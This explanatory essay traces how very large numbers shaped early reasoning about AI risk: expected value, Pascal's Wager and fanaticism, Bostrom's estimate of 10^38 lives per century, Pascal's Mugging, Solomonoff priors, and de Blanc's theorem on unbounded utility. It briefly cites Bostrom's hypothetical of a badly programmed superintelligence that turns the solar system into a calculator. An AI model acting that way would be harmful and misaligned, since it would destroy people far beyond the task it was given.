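# Astronomically large numbers in early AI risk reasoning, and their effect on priorities and norms

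## Expected value, Pascal's Wager and the groups that first worked on AI risk

Between about 2000 and 2012, a few people argued publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do irreversible harm to humanity. They often reasoned with enormous numbers. By one estimate, each century of delay in settling space would lose about 10^38 human lives (a 1 followed by 38 zeros). One thought experiment featured a mugger who threatens a number of people too large to write out in digits. Some readers concluded from such numbers that AI risk deserved more money and attention than any other problem, while others concluded that any method producing such results must be flawed.

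The simplest argument for worrying about AI starts from the claim that humans decide most of what happens on Earth because they are more capable than other animals. Engineers may one day build a machine far more capable than humans, and if its goals do not match human goals, it could end human control of the future. Readers can judge whether this is plausible without estimating how many people will be alive in a million years. Such large numbers enter the argument when somebody has to choose, for example, between paying for mosquito nets, which almost certainly help, and paying for AI research, which probably does nothing.

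### The early organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI. He then began to fear what very capable systems might do, and by 2005 the institute had shifted its focus to this danger, which scientists in the field largely ignored at the time. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, including human extinction. The university closed it in 2024.

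Much of the argument took place on two blogs. Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning where AI was a constant topic.

GiveWell, which was outside this circle, estimates how much good donations do and recommends charities accordingly. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites its 2019 estimate that preventing the death of one young child with malaria nets cost about $3,710. Anyone who asked donors to fund work on AI was competing with charities that could save lives at around that cost.

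### Expected value

To find the expected value of an option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Expected value theory ranks options by that total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* has a simple example. A game costs $1 to play. A fair coin comes down heads and the player wins $3, or it comes down tails and the player wins nothing. After the entry fee, that makes a gain of $2 or a loss of $1, each with probability 1/2:

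(2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2

Playing is worth 50 cents on average and declining is worth nothing, so the player should play. If the prize were cut to $2, playing would also be worth nothing on average, and the two choices would be equally good.

The same calculation works with lives in place of dollars. In a case from Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, a volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. She is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but rough seas give her only a one-in-three chance of reaching it. The expected number of lives saved is one if she heads for the small island and 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33, if she heads for the large one. To maximize expected value, she should head for the large island, even though she has a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

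Expected value is the stakes multiplied by the odds, so a one-in-three chance of saving four people has the same expected value as a one-in-three-million chance of saving four million. Many people who are happy with the first bet are nervous about the second. They have some reason to be, since probabilities are not all equally trustworthy. Long experience supports the claim that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but there is no record of past civilisations that lost control to their machines, so a probability for that event can only express how confident someone is.

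Economists often apply the expected value rule to utility, a measure in which extra value may count for less and less. Wilkinson notes that a utility scale can have a ceiling, so that past some point more lives add almost nothing. Much of the later debate is about whether such a ceiling is reasonable when applied to other people's lives.

### Pascal's Wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left the best-known argument from vast stakes among the notes that became his *Pensées*, published in 1670. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that belief is the best bet, whatever the truth turns out to be. In modern form the choice looks like this, where ∞ stands for salvation and f1, f2 and f3 are ordinary finite values:

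| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f1, f2 and f3 be finite payoffs. Wagering for God has an expected value of (∞ × p) + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite if p is greater than zero. Wagering against God has an expected value of (f2 × p) + f3 × (1 − p), which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value, even if p is only one in a billion.

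Pascal's calculation applies unless the probability that God exists is exactly zero. A strict atheist can insist on zero, but many philosophers hold that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who starts at zero. Pascal's argument therefore applies to nearly everyone who admits they could be wrong.

Critics have attacked every part of it, and two of their objections matter for what follows.

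One objection is that there are many possible gods. The table has one column for the God of Pascal's church and one for everything else, which includes other gods who might reward and punish on other terms. Denis Diderot made this point in 1746, remarking that an imam could argue the same way. The philosopher James Cargile later showed how easily rivals can be invented: for every real number x, imagine a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Each rival offers an infinite reward, so the Wager's argument supports belief in all of them at once. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to treat the infinite rewards as tied and back whichever god is most probable. This is sensible, but it gives up part of what made the Wager attractive, because somebody now has to rank the gods by likelihood, on a question where Pascal had written that "reason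 can decide nothing here".

The other objection is that infinite values make it impossible to rank actions. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) grants all of Pascal's premises and shows that the conclusion still does not follow. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, you have half a chance of an infinite expectation. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss is exactly as good as sincere devotion. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. It is even true of going for a beer, because there is some small chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected value, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

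Hájek argues that the same feature makes Pascal's Wager persuasive and defeats it. Multiplying by infinity makes the size of a probability irrelevant, so Pascal can answer a doubter who thinks God's existence unlikely. But it also means that going on a pilgrimage and going to a bar have the same infinite expected value, as long as each carries some chance of salvation. Hájek holds that any repair must let the prize still override all ordinary considerations while making a smaller chance of it count for less than a larger one.

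### Fanaticism

A finite prize can raise a similar problem if it is large enough. Fanaticism, in the philosophers' sense, is the view that for any certain good, a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good is better. In Wilkinson's formal statement, for any tiny probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble that pays V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure.

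Expected value theory leads to this conclusion if value has no upper limit. The gamble beats the certainty whenever ε × V is greater than v, so V only has to exceed v/ε. In a more extreme version of the captain's choice, a billion people live on the small island, which she can certainly reach, and her chance of reaching the large one is one in a quadrillion (10^−15). Under the theory, she should still head for the large island if more than 10^24 people live there, even though she will almost certainly save nobody and let a billion people die.

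Wilkinson's own example, Dyson's Wager, is closer to the choices that donors face. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second studies how to run computations on positronium, an exotic form of matter that might be common in the far future of the universe. There is a tiny chance that your donation, and only yours, would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is as low as 1 in 10^100, as Wilkinson allows, giving to the positronium research has the higher expected value. The same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

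Kowalczyk points out that Bostrom originally used "fanaticism" for trades between a finite good and a small chance of an infinite one, whereas recent authors mean the finite version defined above. The word can mislead because it sounds like an insult, yet Wilkinson and Kowalczyk both defend forms of fanaticism, arguing that the ways of avoiding it also have strange consequences.

Fanaticism concerns tiny probabilities, so a government that spends heavily to prevent a one-in-ten chance of disaster is not fanatical in this sense, however many lives are at risk. Whether an argument about AI relies on fanaticism therefore depends on the probability in it, and large stakes alone are not enough.

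### Three kinds of large number

Very large numbers differ in ways that matter to arguments about AI risk, so a good objection to one can be useless against another. People on both sides of the AI debate often ignored these differences when they spoke of "astronomical" stakes.

The figure of 10^38 lives is a physical estimate based on the number of stars within reach, the energy they give off, and assumptions about how many lives that energy could support. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it is finite, so a small enough probability can cancel it. For example, a 10^−50 chance of saving 10^38 lives has an expected value of a trillionth of one life.

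*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) builds the number 3^^^^3 with arrows that stand for repeated operations. 3^3 is 27. With a second arrow, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With a third, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), that many layers high, and writing out its digits would take far more atoms than the known universe contains (about 10^80). The fourth arrow repeats the procedure. The number comes from notation alone, not from any count or measurement, and Yudkowsky picked it because a mugger can say it quickly. Multiplying it by a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

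Unlike 10^38 and 3^^^^3, infinity stays the same when it is halved.

The standard replies to Pascal do not defeat the mugger, because the mugger's stakes are finite. Hájek's coin toss ties with outright belief only because the prize is infinite. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, anyone who tosses a coin to decide whether to pay gives up half the expected value. A huge finite number comes close to meeting both of Hájek's conditions for a repaired Wager. The many-gods reply is also weaker here. Yudkowsky accepts it against Pascal, since it is easy to argue that equal infinities cancel out, but finite prospects cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. The slightest mismatch, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Bostrom (2009) makes the point humorously in *Pascal's mugging*, where Pascal admits to growing doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures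 him that the powers on offer are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Another objection is that so many people could not exist. This is a natural objection to 3^^^^3, at least if the observable universe is all there is. It fails against 10^38, which is far smaller than the number of atoms in the known universe. A critic of the 10^38 estimate has to dispute the astronomy, the assumption that people will ever settle space, or the moral claim that a life that never begins is a loss.

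Other critics propose ignoring very small probabilities. This resolves the mugger and positronium cases, but its effect on the case for AI work is less clear because that case involves two probabilities. Someone might put the chance that AI ends human control at one in ten, which is too high for any sensible rule to exclude. The chance that one donor's cheque decides the outcome is vastly smaller. Early arguments about AI risk did not always make clear which of these probabilities was being multiplied by 10^38.

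Another reply to Pascal is to deny that anything has infinite value, but *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) argues that only some people can do this. A person deciding for herself can say that she does not want heaven infinitely much. Someone who judges the world by adding up the value of every life in it cannot give this reply, because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many lives, and Bostrom takes current cosmology to suggest that the universe probably is infinite. Such sums then cannot guide ordinary good deeds any more than wagers, since adding even 10^38 happy lives to an infinite total does not change it.

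## How future lives were counted, from nuclear winter to "Astronomical Waste"

The figure of 10^38 lives comes from a short philosophy paper Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Other writers had been counting unborn generations for at least twenty years by then, and they started because of nuclear weapons.

### The victims of a nuclear war

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues concluded that a large nuclear war could cause a long, severe cold, because smoke from burning cities and dust from ground-level explosions would block sunlight. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for such a war, but now it seemed possible that everybody would die. Some people thought this made little difference, because the human population was only about ten times larger than that limit.

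Sagan answered in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that they had left out most of the loss by counting only the people the war would kill. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years, and ten million years of human survival, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 consecutive lifetimes, so with about five billion people alive at any one time, 500 trillion people (5 × 10^14) are still to come. By this measure, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills "only" hundreds of millions.

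Sagan's policy advice didn't depend on this sum. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their arsenals below the level that could set off the climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He thought it wise to consider the worst case, "especially when its probability is not extremely small". The 500 trillion figure strengthened his case, but a reader who cared only about people already alive could have agreed with all of his advice.

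A year earlier, Jonathan Schell had separated the two losses with a thought experiment in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), in which a substance sterilises everyone on Earth but does no other harm. Nobody dies any sooner, but the species ends when the last people die of old age. If that is a terrible outcome, then extinction is bad for some reason besides the early deaths it usually involves.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing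 the last 1% could prevent nearly all of civilised history.

Parfit gave no number of future people, and he said that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the largest sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. The other group sees little value in the mere sum. They care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Their case against extinction depends on a long future, but it doesn't grow stronger in proportion to the number of people in that future.

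In the same chapter, Parfit admitted that he had not found a satisfactory theory of how to value future people. Classical utilitarianism implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Anyone who adds up the value of future lives has to face this problem.

### Existential risk and a century of wasted starlight

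In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named the wider worry "existential risk" and defined it as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world tyranny that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom did not count it as existential because humanity could recover from it. A tyranny that permanently blocked all further development would count, even if billions of people lived on under it.

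Advanced AI was on his list from the start. He ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end very roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

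The definition mentions humanity's "potential", so anyone who wants to know how bad an existential catastrophe would be has to estimate the size of that potential. Later in 2002 the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković tried to estimate it in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. He was interested in what humanity loses by waiting. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, and he asked how many lives the unused light could have supported.

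His calculation covers the Local Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which he treats as shining about as brightly as 10^12 suns. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for processing one bit of information, and the minimum is lower at lower temperatures. At the temperature of empty space, a century of the supercluster's light would be enough to process about 5 × 10^70 bits. Ćirković assumed that a future civilisation could put a tenth of this to use, leaving 5 × 10^69 bits. He then divided by 10^23 bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being:

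(5 × 10^69) ÷ 10^23 = 5 × 10^46 lives per century of delay

Ćirković labelled his other main equations with asterisks and this one with three exclamation marks. The division is the weakest step, because Dyson's figure describes how complex a person is, and it isn't obvious that a whole lifetime uses up the same number of bits.

### How Bostrom reached 10^38

Bostrom knew this estimate but thought it unsuitable as a lower bound, because no known technology could use starlight nearly that efficiently. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated a more cautious figure in four steps.

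1. The Virgo Supercluster, another name for the same group of galaxies, contains about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. This number comes from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and it assumes very advanced nanotechnology.
3. All the stars together could therefore power 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55 operations per second.
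4. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so the computers could run 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people.

This is the number of people who could be alive at the same time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century. Bostrom assumed that simulating enough of their surroundings to make the experience convincing would take little extra computing power.

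For readers who doubt that a person can be simulated, he gave a second estimate that assumed ordinary human bodies. If about 10^10 people could live around an average star, then 10^13 stars could support 10^23 people. This is 10^15 times smaller than the first estimate but still more than ten trillion times the Earth's population.

Bostrom also expressed both losses per second. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so 10^38 lives per century is about 3 × 10^28 per second, which he rounds up to 10^29. The biological version comes to about 3 × 10^13, or thirty trillion, lives per second, though the copy on his website says "over ten trillion". *An animated introduction to longtermism (feat. Robert Miles)*, a video script, attributes a figure of 100 trillion lives per second to Bostrom. That is about three times what his inputs give, and it may come from an earlier wording of the paper.

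None of this would have bothered Bostrom much, because he wrote that the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. If a brain turned out to need a thousand times more computing power than he assumed, the estimate would drop to 10^35, and the argument would be no less persuasive. This makes the argument robust to such errors, but it also means that most of the scientific detail has no bearing on the conclusion. A reader who wants to resist the conclusion has to find an assumption that removes the large number altogether or makes it irrelevant.

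### Why safety beats speed

At this point Bostrom seems to have an argument for rushing. Bringing space settlement forward by a single second would result in 10^29 extra lives, and he remarked that few other charitable causes could compete. Taken alone, this argument would lead a utilitarian to put all her money into faster technology.

Delay would lose some of those lives, but all of them would be lost if something destroyed humanity before it settled space. To compare the two losses, suppose that a settled supercluster would support people at a steady rate for a billion years. Delaying the start by one year loses a billionth of the total. Cutting the chance of total failure by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, ten million times as much. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a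 delay of over ten million years.

The number 10^38 does not affect this comparison, because it appears in both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction and so cancels out. Even if space could support only a thousand people at a time, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years, provided that people could live there for a billion years. Safety takes priority because the future could be so much longer than any delay that people could realistically cause. The enormous population matters only when comparing either goal with other good causes, such as preventing malaria.

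Bostrom overstated his case a little when he went on to say that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space, this outweighs their effect on the date. On his assumptions, a one-year delay does as much harm as a one-in-a-billion drop in that probability. If a project brought settlement forward by ten years and changed the odds by less than one in a hundred million, its effect on the date would still matter more. In practice such a project is hard to imagine, because anything that speeds up powerful technology probably affects the danger too. Someone who had hoped to hurry AI along for the sake of future people now had a reason to slow down and make it safe.

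The *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, an online effective altruism forum, reaches the same result by a different argument, drawing on a 2013 post by Paul Christiano. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so there is no reason to expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its usable resources each year, or perhaps a billionth over a decade. If the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade is 0.1%, the expected loss from the catastrophe is a thousandth of everything, about a million times the loss from a decade's delay.

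The entry also records a change in how people use "astronomical waste." Bostrom meant the resources that go to waste while humanity waits. Later writers often mean the loss of the entire future through extinction, which Bostrom told utilitarians to worry about instead of delay. Some prefer "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's numbers require that people, or their digital successors, can spread between the stars. If they can't, there is no astronomical waste in his original sense, because nobody would have used the starlight. Extinction would still prevent a great many lives. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, estimates that a humanity that never leaves the Earth could expect at least 100 trillion more, which is not far from Sagan's figure. That is about 24 zeros shorter than Bostrom's number for a single century, but still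 more than ten thousand times today's population.

The space that humanity might settle also has to be empty. If another civilisation would fill the supercluster anyway, its resources would not go to waste if humans failed to arrive, although the lives they supported would not be human. Ćirković assumed that we are the first technological civilisation in the region. Bostrom kept to one supercluster partly because we can be less certain that nobody else gets there first in a larger region. But in a later passage, which readers collected under the title *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he assumed that the observable universe contains no other civilisations and estimated at least 10^58 human lives.

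The assumption that the supercluster is unoccupied would have to be almost certainly false to change the conclusion. A 90% chance that it is already taken would reduce 10^38 to 10^37. Peter (2007), an investor and blogger, made much the same point in *Astronomical Waste*, a post named after Bostrom's paper. He accepted that a very high probability of prior occupants would defeat the conclusion, but said he had found no plausible argument for one that high. He took the paper as a reminder to spend more time thinking about risks such as AI and asteroids.

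The future lives must also be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to cross space should be able to offer at least as much. Peter considered whether populations might grow until life was barely worth living, and judged that this would change where donors should give only if its probability were well above 50%. That seems right if the worst case is a life worth roughly nothing. If future lives could be much worse than that, their large number could make the future a disaster.

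Some philosophers go further and deny that even happy future lives count in favour of survival. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes an antinatalist position on which it would be wrong to choose survival over extinction, even if the additional people would be happy and make nobody else worse off. Few people accept this position, but it shows that philosophers still disagree about why extinction would be bad, more than twenty years after Bostrom's paper and more than forty after Parfit's book.

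Adding up lives also requires that a person's welfare count just as much no matter how many other people are already happy. Bostrom thought he could relax this requirement. Someone might value diversity, for instance, and find that each extra trillion people adds less of it than the last. The total will still be enormous as long as some significant part of what she values keeps growing with the population. But if everything she values levels off at a ceiling, the argument no longer works.

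Bostrom's conclusion probably depends most on his assumption about time. He counted a life in the distant future as equal to a life today, and said that "some degree" of discounting would leave his conclusion intact. But at a constant discount rate of 1% a year, each year of waiting makes a benefit count for about 1% less, so a one-year delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1%. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay, instead of ten million. At that rate, even 10^38 lives that begin 10,000 years from now count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one life today.

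So Bostrom's remark is true only if the discount rate is extremely small or falls towards zero over time. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because they hold that a person's happiness matters just as much whenever she lives. Bostrom noted that they might have trouble sticking to this principle if our actions could affect infinitely many people, and he set that case aside.

### People who are already alive

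The paper's main argument assumes the total view, on which adding happy people makes the world better. Many readers don't share this view. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who already exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom spent about a third of his paper on this alternative and reached a quite different conclusion there.

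The words "will exist anyway" exclude most future people, as Bostrom explained in a footnote. Any action with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it leads to a different set of people. Nearly everyone in the distant future will therefore exist only because of choices we have yet to make.

If nobody now alive survives to see space settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people living in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that, in this case, someone who holds the person-affecting view should regard existential risk as very important but "not completely dominating", and should direct her efforts wherever she can do the most good.

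Bostrom then questioned this assumption. Medicine might halt ageing, or advanced AI might transform technology within a few decades, and some people now alive might live to enjoy the results. Many leading technologists thought such developments fairly likely. Bostrom asked sceptics to consider how unreliable technological forecasts have been, and concluded that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below about 1%.

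Bostrom argued that a 1% chance of an astronomically large good could still be astronomically valuable. He spoke of living for perhaps billions of subjective years. A person with a 1% chance of a billion more years has an expected gain of ten million years, compared with the 40 she would lose in an ordinary death. This reasoning works only if the later years keep their value. Bostrom admitted that more money does little for someone as rich as Bill Gates, but he thought new technology might provide better ways to turn resources into well-being, for example by expanding people's mental powers.

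A 1% chance is far too large for this to be a case of fanaticism, but the number has little evidence behind it. A long record of bad forecasts is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that ageing will never be cured, but it cannot show whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. The difference seems unimportant because the possible gain is so large that even 0.01% of a billion years is 100,000 years. Although this passage is meant for people who reject the main argument, it again uses a very large number to make up for a probability that nobody knows.

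Someone who wants humanity to settle space can wait ten million years, but if she wants her own contemporaries to be there, speed matters too, because more of them die of old age every year. Bostrom concluded that someone with this second aim has to weigh the risk of dying before the technology arrives against the risk that it kills everyone. He returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing. His often-quoted maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", was addressed to utilitarians who hold the total view.

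### Larger totals and smaller probabilities

The numbers grew ten years later. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quoted Parfit's comparison of the two wars and estimated how many lives the difference might contain, which Parfit had not done. Its three estimates are totals for the whole future, whereas the 10^38 of 2003 was a loss per century.

| Assumption | Years of life | Lives of about 100 years |
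|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Biological humans throughout the accessible universe | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Simulated minds throughout the accessible universe | 10^54 | 10^52 |

Bostrom then multiplied these totals by very small reductions in risk. He started with the lowest, 10^16 lives, which excludes space travel and simulated minds. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would be worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

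He gave the largest estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which reduces 10^52 lives to an expected 10^50. He then considered reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−20. He wrote that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^20 lives. But 10^50 × 10^−20 is 10^30, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The slip doesn't weaken his case, but it does show how little intuition helps in checking sums this large, since an error of that size makes no visible difference. The philosopher David Thorstad later proposed more substantial corrections to this kind of arithmetic.

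The tiny probabilities here measure how much a single action changes the chance of a catastrophe, which is itself much larger. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10% to 20%, though he stressed that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. He also called the size of the stakes perhaps the strongest reason for judging the risk "significant". That makes sense only if "risk" means the expected loss, because a larger future population does not make a catastrophe more likely.

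Based on these sums, Bostrom wrote that "one might consequently argue" that even the smallest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain rescue of a billion people. He added that saving a billion people would almost certainly change existential risk too, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. Nobody can measure a change of 10^−20 in the probability of human extinction, or tell whether a particular grant, law or research paper raises or lowers it. If every action has some effect of this size, the calculation gives each one enormous weight without showing whether its effect is good or bad.

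Bostrom proposed a practical rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He described it as a rule of thumb at best, since preventing such catastrophes is not the only moral aim. He meant it to help people who want to benefit humanity as a whole decide where to put their limited time and money.

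## Pascal's Mugging: a problem for an ideal reasoner, 2006–2013

Bostrom based his figure of 10^38 lives on the number of stars. The numbers in Pascal's Mugging are far larger and aren't estimates of anything. The puzzle began as a worry about how to design an AI. Yudkowsky discussed a variant of it in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and the mathematician Peter de Blanc. By October 2007 he still had no answer that satisfied him, so he posed the puzzle to readers of Overcoming Bias.

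In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world in the film of that name) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The claim is absurd but not self-contradictory, so a careful reasoner gives it some probability above zero. Yudkowsky wanted to know what a machine would do if it calculated that probability by the best rule available and multiplied it by the stakes.

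### A rule for starting probabilities

Any machine that learns from evidence needs starting probabilities. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general rule for setting them, which formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Under this rule, each hypothesis is a computer program that generates the machine's observations. Each extra bit (a one or zero) in the program halves the hypothesis's starting probability, so a hypothesis K bits long begins at about 2^−K.

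No real computer can apply the rule in full, because it would have to examine every possible program, so theorists use the Solomonoff prior as a model of ideal learning. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, uses this prior.

Evidence strong enough to satisfy this rule is common, although the rule looks strict. Yudkowsky returned to the puzzle in 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*, which gives the example of a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify. Its prior probability is 1 in 1,048,576, and raising it to even odds takes evidence about a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results gets evidence that strong, and ends up believing in a sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

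The mugger's claim is also longer than it sounds, because a full description has to include the laws of the outer universe, the mugger's connection to it and their reasons for wanting five dollars. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits. The threat then starts with a probability of about 10^−301. That is low enough to dismiss a threat against all of Bostrom's 10^38 future people, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by it makes no noticeable difference to the size of the number.

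Most people would dismiss the mugger. Yudkowsky worried that a machine couldn't, because it has only its code, with no separate common sense to review that code and overrule an absurd result. Unless the tiny probabilities cancelled exactly, the remote possibility with the largest stakes would determine everything the machine did, and the fate of the Earth would hardly affect its decisions.

Yudkowsky wouldn't pay either, writing that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the money on such grounds. He took his refusal as a sign that his mind didn't follow Solomonoff's rule combined with expected value, but he couldn't say what criterion it followed instead. He thought he might have an answer if he could write that criterion down.

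### How the stakes outrun the penalty

The arrows come from a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which 3^^3 is a tower of three threes. Adding just one more layer gives 3^^4, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. To get from there to 3^^^^3, make a list in which each number sets the height of the next tower of threes:

1. 3
2. a tower 3 layers high, which is about 7.6 trillion
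3. a tower 7.6 trillion layers high, which is 3^^^3
4. a tower 3^^^3 layers high

The number 3^^^^3 is the entry at position 3^^^3 on this list.

A computer program that defines 3^^^^3 is still short, and changing three arrows to four takes very few extra bits. If the change takes ten extra bits, the probability of the mugger's story falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims rises from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3.

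*Pascal's Muggle* uses smaller numbers to find where the penalty fails. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100). A complete description of another universe and its ruler plausibly needs more than about 332 bits, which puts its probability below 10^−100 and makes the offer worth less than one life. If the mugger instead offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the description would need more than a googol bits to offset the higher stakes. That is over 10^20 bits for every atom in the known universe. But defining a googolplex takes only slightly more code than defining a googol, so the larger offer barely increases the penalty.

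A stricter penalty on program length doesn't help. As the allowed length increases, the largest number a program can print grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, a fact associated with the "Busy Beaver" numbers that Tibor Radó described in 1962. The stakes will therefore repeatedly outgrow any computable penalty based on length.

The problem arises even without a mugger. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that you can mug yourself by wondering whether some ordinary action secretly decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. An ideal reasoner considers every program, so it considers these possibilities too. Possible worlds in which it affects 3^^4 people dominate its calculation until it reaches those in which it affects 3^^5 people, and there is always a larger case.

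*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* has a simple worked version. Take a program with a fixed part of C bits that reproduces everything the machine has seen so far, plus about log m bits to specify a whole number m. Its starting probability is about 2^−C ÷ m. If the universe it describes contains m units of value, it contributes this much to the expected total:

(2^−C ÷ m) × m = 2^−C

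Each of the infinitely many values of m contributes the same amount, so the total has no limit. If value grows faster than m, the contributions grow with m.

This is worse than losing five dollars, because the theory gives no answer when the sums have no limit. An expected value maximiser who pays the mugger at least has an answer, however unpopular, as a comment in *Tactics against Pascal's Mugging* (2013) points out.

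### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the trouble extends well beyond Solomonoff's particular rule. The environment in the proof is an unknown function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (the result). The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one, k. The expected utility of k is a sum over every hypothesis f that the agent entertains:

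EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

Here p(f) is the probability of the hypothesis, and U is the value of the result it predicts. The theorem has three conditions, where φ_n is the nth program on a list of all programs.

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its past observations.
- A computer could calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the program's place on the list: p(φ_n) ≥ p̄(n) > 0.
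- Utility is unbounded, and its size never falls below that of some unbounded function Ū that a computer could calculate: |U(n)| ≥ |Ū(n)|.

Under these conditions the sum does not converge for any untried input.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints when given k. B reaches or exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that agrees with every past observation and then, on input k, gives a result at least as valuable (or as bad) as that number. The probability of each such hypothesis has a computable lower limit, so the inverse of the probability stays below some computable function q. Each time B reaches or exceeds q, there is a hypothesis whose utility is at least as large in magnitude as the inverse of its probability. The expected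 utility sum multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its utility, so it has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and cannot converge.

Even a billion years of experience wouldn't help, because the troublesome hypotheses would fit whatever the agent had already seen.

If utility is bounded, the sum always converges. De Blanc therefore concluded that a computable utility function gives well-defined expected values in this setting if and only if it is bounded.

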